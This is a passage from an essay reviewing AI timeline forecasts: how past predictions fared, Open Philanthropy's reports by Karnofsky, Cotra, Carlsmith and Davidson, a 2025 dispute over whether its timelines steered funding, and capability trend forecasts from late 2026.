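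Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts, but that its "expert authority" column had 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. That column apparently recorded the forecasting method, marking forecasts that relied on an expert's judgment without further argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was counted as an expert.

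Grace did not have time to repeat the analysis with the right labels. Armstrong instead regrouped the forecasts by field and counted how many were for 10 to 25 years ahead and how many were for more than 75 years ahead.

| Group | 10–25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
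| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people outside these fields seem to have expected a much longer wait. This removes the evidence that experts and laypeople make similar forecasts, but it doesn't show that the experts' forecasts are more accurate. In a post of the same title, Sotala accepted the correction but argued that the paper's broader conclusion still held, because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychological research suggested that people rarely develop expertise in tasks like this.

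Muehlhauser cut this claim from the review in July 2016. He had repeated it only indirectly, as part of Grace's list of common complaints about AI forecasts. The error did not affect the paper's table of the conditions under which experts perform well, such as prompt feedback on their judgments, and he kept citing the paper for that table.

### What long-range forecasts can show

The failures of early AI forecasters are less informative because it is unclear how other long-range forecasts turned out. In September 2016, Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* examined predictions from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Albright (2002) had judged about 80% of the book's forecasts about computers and communication correct, compared with less than half in every other field, and attributed the difference to steady trends already visible in 1967.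 Optimists could cite this result as easily as sceptics cite Simon's forecasts.

Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he had learned little from past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. Many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a program that plays excellent chess and does nothing else might fulfill a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, which makes it hard to judge someone who is right half the time, since that is a good result if they claimed 50% confidence but a bad one if they claimed 90%.

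A high score may also just mean that the questions were easy, and most exercises offer no simple baseline for comparison. Many forecasters had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check their forecasts. When one method does better than another, few studies can show that the method was the reason. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting avoid many of these problems, but the "long-term" results he published in 2005 were mostly for forecasts three to five years ahead.

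Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study from Bryce Space and Technology, whose earlier work for the US government produced the 2012 report he relied on in the review. In the new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. About 35% succeeded, with rates of 48% for forecasts based on quantitative trends and 16% for those based on expert opinion.

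These figures seem to favour trends over experts, as the review had assumed. However, all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the experts' lower success rate could reflect a weak report rather than a weak method. Success rates barely changed with the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those longer than 20 years. This is partly because the scoring rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one.

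Muehlhauser found further problems in the scoring. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, and Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. He also gave an error of zero to some forecasts that something would not happen or would not change. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

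Open Philanthropy responded by continuing to make numerical forecasts of its own and scoring them later. In 2019 it also commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a forecasting website, which Prieto (2023) analysed in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Open Philanthropy reports that about 70% of these forecasts did better than chance, and that accuracy did not fall as the time to the outcome grew. But by 2023, no forecast from 2019 could have run for much more than four years.

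The track record therefore gives little support to either side of the argument about AI timelines. Simon, Minsky and Good are examples of how brilliant insiders can be wrong by decades, which is a good reason to distrust a narrow range of dates. But their mistakes can't be used to work out how many years to add to a forecast made in 2015 by different people using different evidence. The successful computing forecasts of 1967 aren't a good reason to trust AI timelines either, because it is much easier to predict that computers will become cheaper and more capable than to predict when one will be able to do a surgeon's job.

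## How Open Philanthropy used the review and what came after it

In May 2016, the month Muehlhauser added past forecasts to the review, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and leader at the time, published a post explaining why the organisation planned to make AI risk a high priority. He argued that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years. He agreed with Muehlhauser that very little could be learned from surveys and trends, so he based the 10% figure mainly on other evidence.

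### Transformative AI as a new target

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. People could disagree about whether a given change was that large, so he added a more detailed version. AI could meet it in any of three ways:

- by doing everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition;
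- by doing the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of human workers;
- by driving such a transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

This target is mostly easier to reach than HLMI because the machine doesn't need to be broadly capable. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it couldn't drive a bus. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI would probably be transformative. That is less clear for Muehlhauser's definition, because a machine at the top of his cost limit would be too expensive to meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs.

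He called his 10% "moderately" robust, meaning he was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would produce at least that figure, and he was highly confident that it would produce at least 1%. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. Without the forecast, he wrote, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority.

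### What the review contributed to the 10%

Karnofsky discussed surveys and trends first because he expected readers to find them the most natural evidence, and he cited Muehlhauser's review for both. In the TOP100 survey, the median and mean dates for a 10% chance of HLMI both fell within the 20-year period he was considering. The hardware estimates suggested that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, or had a reasonable chance of doing so by 2036. He thought all this supported his view but gave "relatively little to go on".

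His main objection to the surveys was that respondents had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He also suspected that some had extrapolated from past progress without accounting for new money, such as the $500 million Google had paid for the AI laboratory DeepMind and the $1 billion OpenAI's funders had committed.

Karnofsky gave more weight to detailed conversations with the researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others were compiling a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. The list was not clearly long, many of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. A long list of unrelated problems would have suggested that transformative AI was far away.

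Recent progress made shared solutions more plausible. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had improved image recognition, speech recognition and play at the board game Go. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Karnofsky reported that the people working on the list, taken together, saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

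This was a more careful version of Muehlhauser's reasoning from missing abilities. It still relied on subjective judgment, and outsiders could not check it because the list was unpublished. Karnofsky acknowledged that his three main advisers were friends, were early in their careers and did not represent the field. He did not expect the post to convince many readers on this point.

The review also served as a check on the advisers. Karnofsky wrote that he would be thinking "quite differently" if surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if trends had clearly shown that brain-scale computing was several decades away. The survey could have produced such a result, but the hardware estimates were much less likely to because they varied too widely to make any date clear.

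He used the past-forecasts study to answer the objection that AI researchers had raised false alarms before. He accepted that they had been too optimistic in at least one period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them. But he saw little sign of the same optimism after the mid-1970s, and thought there had been too few false alarms to count strongly against his view. This is a fair reading of the study but a weak defence, because if experts rarely made medium-term forecasts of HLMI after the 1970s, their record from those decades has few successes as well as few failures.

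### From the brain's computation to the cost of training

Open Philanthropy's staff worked on more detailed methods over the next several years. Open Philanthropy lists their reports together but says it has no "institutional view" on AI because its staff often disagree.

Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report addressed a gap in the hardware forecasts by using four methods to estimate how much computation it would take to match the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. These estimates made the uncertainty easier to use in a model, but the two figures still differ by a factor of a million.

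Ajeya Cotra used the brain differently in the report that she released with *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020. The older forecasts asked when a computer powerful enough to *run* a brain's worth of computation would become affordable. Cotra asked when someone could afford to *train* a transformative system, which takes far more computation than running it for a second or an hour. Her model, known as "biological anchors", works roughly as follows:

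1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much computation the leading developers could buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
4. Find the probability that the amount they can afford has reached the amount they need.

Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors, for the first step. A commenter in a later forum discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, quotes her assumptions for each one. The "horizon" in three of the anchors is roughly how long a system must act before it can learn whether it did well.

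| Anchor | Basis of the comparison | Median training operations, 2020 | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a person grows up | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A network that runs on about as much computation as a brain, with quick feedback | 10^31 | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has information | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
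| Medium horizon | The brain-based network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long horizon | The brain-based network with very slow feedback | 10^38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | What evolution computed in producing human brains | 10^41 | 2 years |

The largest median is ten trillion times the smallest, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports Cotra's best guess as an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her more conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090 and her more aggressive ones to 2040. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, matching her aggressive case from 2020.

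Judging from their methods, Cotra's model can be seen as a revival of the brain comparison that Muehlhauser had given "very little weight". It deals with some of his objections better than others. It explicitly accounts for better algorithms, which the older calculations left out. To estimate how fast algorithms improve, Cotra could use a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that matching a 2012 image-recognition system took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that for all six anchors and capped the total improvement.

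Two of Muehlhauser's other objections remain. The brain does not work much like a computer, so it is unclear why the computation done by the brain, or by evolution, should be a guide to what an engineer needs. The model also assumes that enough computation and steady algorithmic progress will produce the necessary software, an assumption he warned against with his honeybee example.

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reviewed Cotra's report alongside a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the whole approach invalid. Alexander gave the approach some weight, assuming that engineered products are usually within a few orders of magnitude of natural ones in efficiency, and that computation drives progress fairly reliably. The first assumption has limited support. In the later discussion, one defender of the report said the evidence for a steady gap between natural and artificial designs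 came from an eight-page document, and called it "very small and fragile".

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but he changed the settings in her spreadsheet to the ones he thought were right and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose a date first and then find parameters to fit it. Muehlhauser had raised a similar worry in the review. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

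### Davidson's reports and Karnofsky's summary

In his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) using almost no information about the technology. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the basic model treats each year since the field began in 1956 as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. Each failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

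For example, suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave the first year a 1-in-300 chance of success. After 64 years of failure, the standard rule for updating in such cases gives a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, of success in the next 16 years. Davidson also considered versions that count growth in researchers and computation as extra attempts, and his overall estimate was about 8% by 2036. The method requires no guesses about the brain, but it leaves out most evidence about how close researchers are to success.

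In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in January 2023, Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He gave about even odds that it would take less than three years. His model includes the effect of AI speeding up AI research before it becomes transformative, which Cotra's had left out and which makes earlier dates more likely. Davidson's model also quantifies a possibility that Muehlhauser had only described, that machines good at AI research could quickly reach the remaining milestones.

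Karnofsky had combined the evidence into his own forecast before Davidson published that report. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His figure for 2036 had barely changed since the 2016 post, despite several long reports, but those reports did allow him to add a median, which the post did not give.

Cotra also defined transformative AI differently from Karnofsky's 2016 definition. She defined it as software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. At that rate the world economy would more than double in four years. An AI that could take over just over half of paid work might meet Karnofsky's definition without speeding up growth that much, so median forecasts of 2050 or 2060 for Cotra's transformative AI may be consistent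 with earlier dates for AI that many people would call human-level.

### Whether long timelines steered the money

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (20 December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its funding. He pointed to Cotra's median of about 30 years and to Carlsmith's report, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He said that Open Philanthropy staff had told him these views would determine MIRI's chances of funding. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought disaster more likely, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He said that evidence that staff had merely been free to disagree would not change his mind.

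Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that many grants made sense only if AI might arrive sooner than Cotra's median. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than those Yudkowsky described. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence. As evidence, Shlegeris quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% chance within 20 years was important to how highly Open Philanthropy prioritised AI risk.

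Another commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that in 2020 the organisation's view was roughly a 30-year median AI timeline and a 10% risk of ruin, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to technical grants. An Open Philanthropy staff member had once refused to tell the commenter their view on a question because they did not want grantees to adapt their beliefs to the funder's.

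Karnofsky also replied that he now put the chance of transformative AI above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", and accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he argued that a poor forecast can still lead to good decisions. A 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed high enough to justify urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

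Some commenters disputed Yudkowsky's account of what people had believed. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, reported a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, including him, gave their median dates for AGI. The middle date was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had expected AGI within 10 to 20 years.

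Cotra's model also predicted higher AI training costs than some outside forecasters did. According to one commenter, it predicted in 2020 that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, forecasters with strong records on other questions predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050.

Yudkowsky did not accept a stated 10% chance as a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers that the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink within a week. He also argued that researchers learn what a funder wants to hear, so money offered "just in case" tends to produce harmful papers.

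The 2016 post is the strongest evidence against the claim that a 30-year median controlled the funding, because Karnofsky wrote it years before the dispute and tied the whole programme's priority to the possibility of an earlier date. It does not show what individual grants were for, and Shlegeris offered no breakdown of them. There is also evidence that medians mattered, since Cotra (2021) wrote in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, that a median of 2032 rather than 2050 would change Open Philanthropy's priorities.

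Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast had a median of 2050, and a reader could easily remember that date and forget the 18% chance by 2036.

### The ten-year prediction and forecasts in late 2026

Muehlhauser confidently predicted that there would be no HLMI within ten years. That period ended on 12 October 2025, and he was right. No machine could then do the work of roofers, plumbers, electricians, nurses and many others. Those jobs make up far more than the 5% of occupations that his definition exempts. The generous cost limit made no difference, because no such machine was available at any price.

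This prediction was easy to get right. The typical TOP100 scientist had also thought HLMI unlikely by then, so being right barely distinguishes Muehlhauser from the experts he reviewed. His 70% interval, from about 2025 to 2135, is a more interesting test, and current forecasts cluster near its early end.

METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If the trend continued for another year, it would reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

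METR measures what AI can do rather than the price of hardware, so its trend allows a kind of extrapolation that Muehlhauser did not have in 2015. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the trend can't be used to predict when HLMI, which includes manual work, will arrive. The trend is more relevant to his loss-of-control definition, which covers only a few occupations, including AI research and computer security.

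The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, also focuses on AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a much higher standard than Muehlhauser's, which was matching the median worker in most occupations, so if the forecast is right, AI could pass his standard within about 13 years of the review.

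The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. Full automation is probably the closest of these targets to HLMI, though it is stricter if it means every job rather than 95% of them.

All of these dates fall within Muehlhauser's interval, but the interval gave readers little reason to think them likely. He did not say how he spread his 70% across the 110 years. If he spread it evenly, 2025 to 2040 would have received less than 10%. Erdil, who expects a later date than the AI Futures Project does, gives full automation about a 50% chance by 2040.
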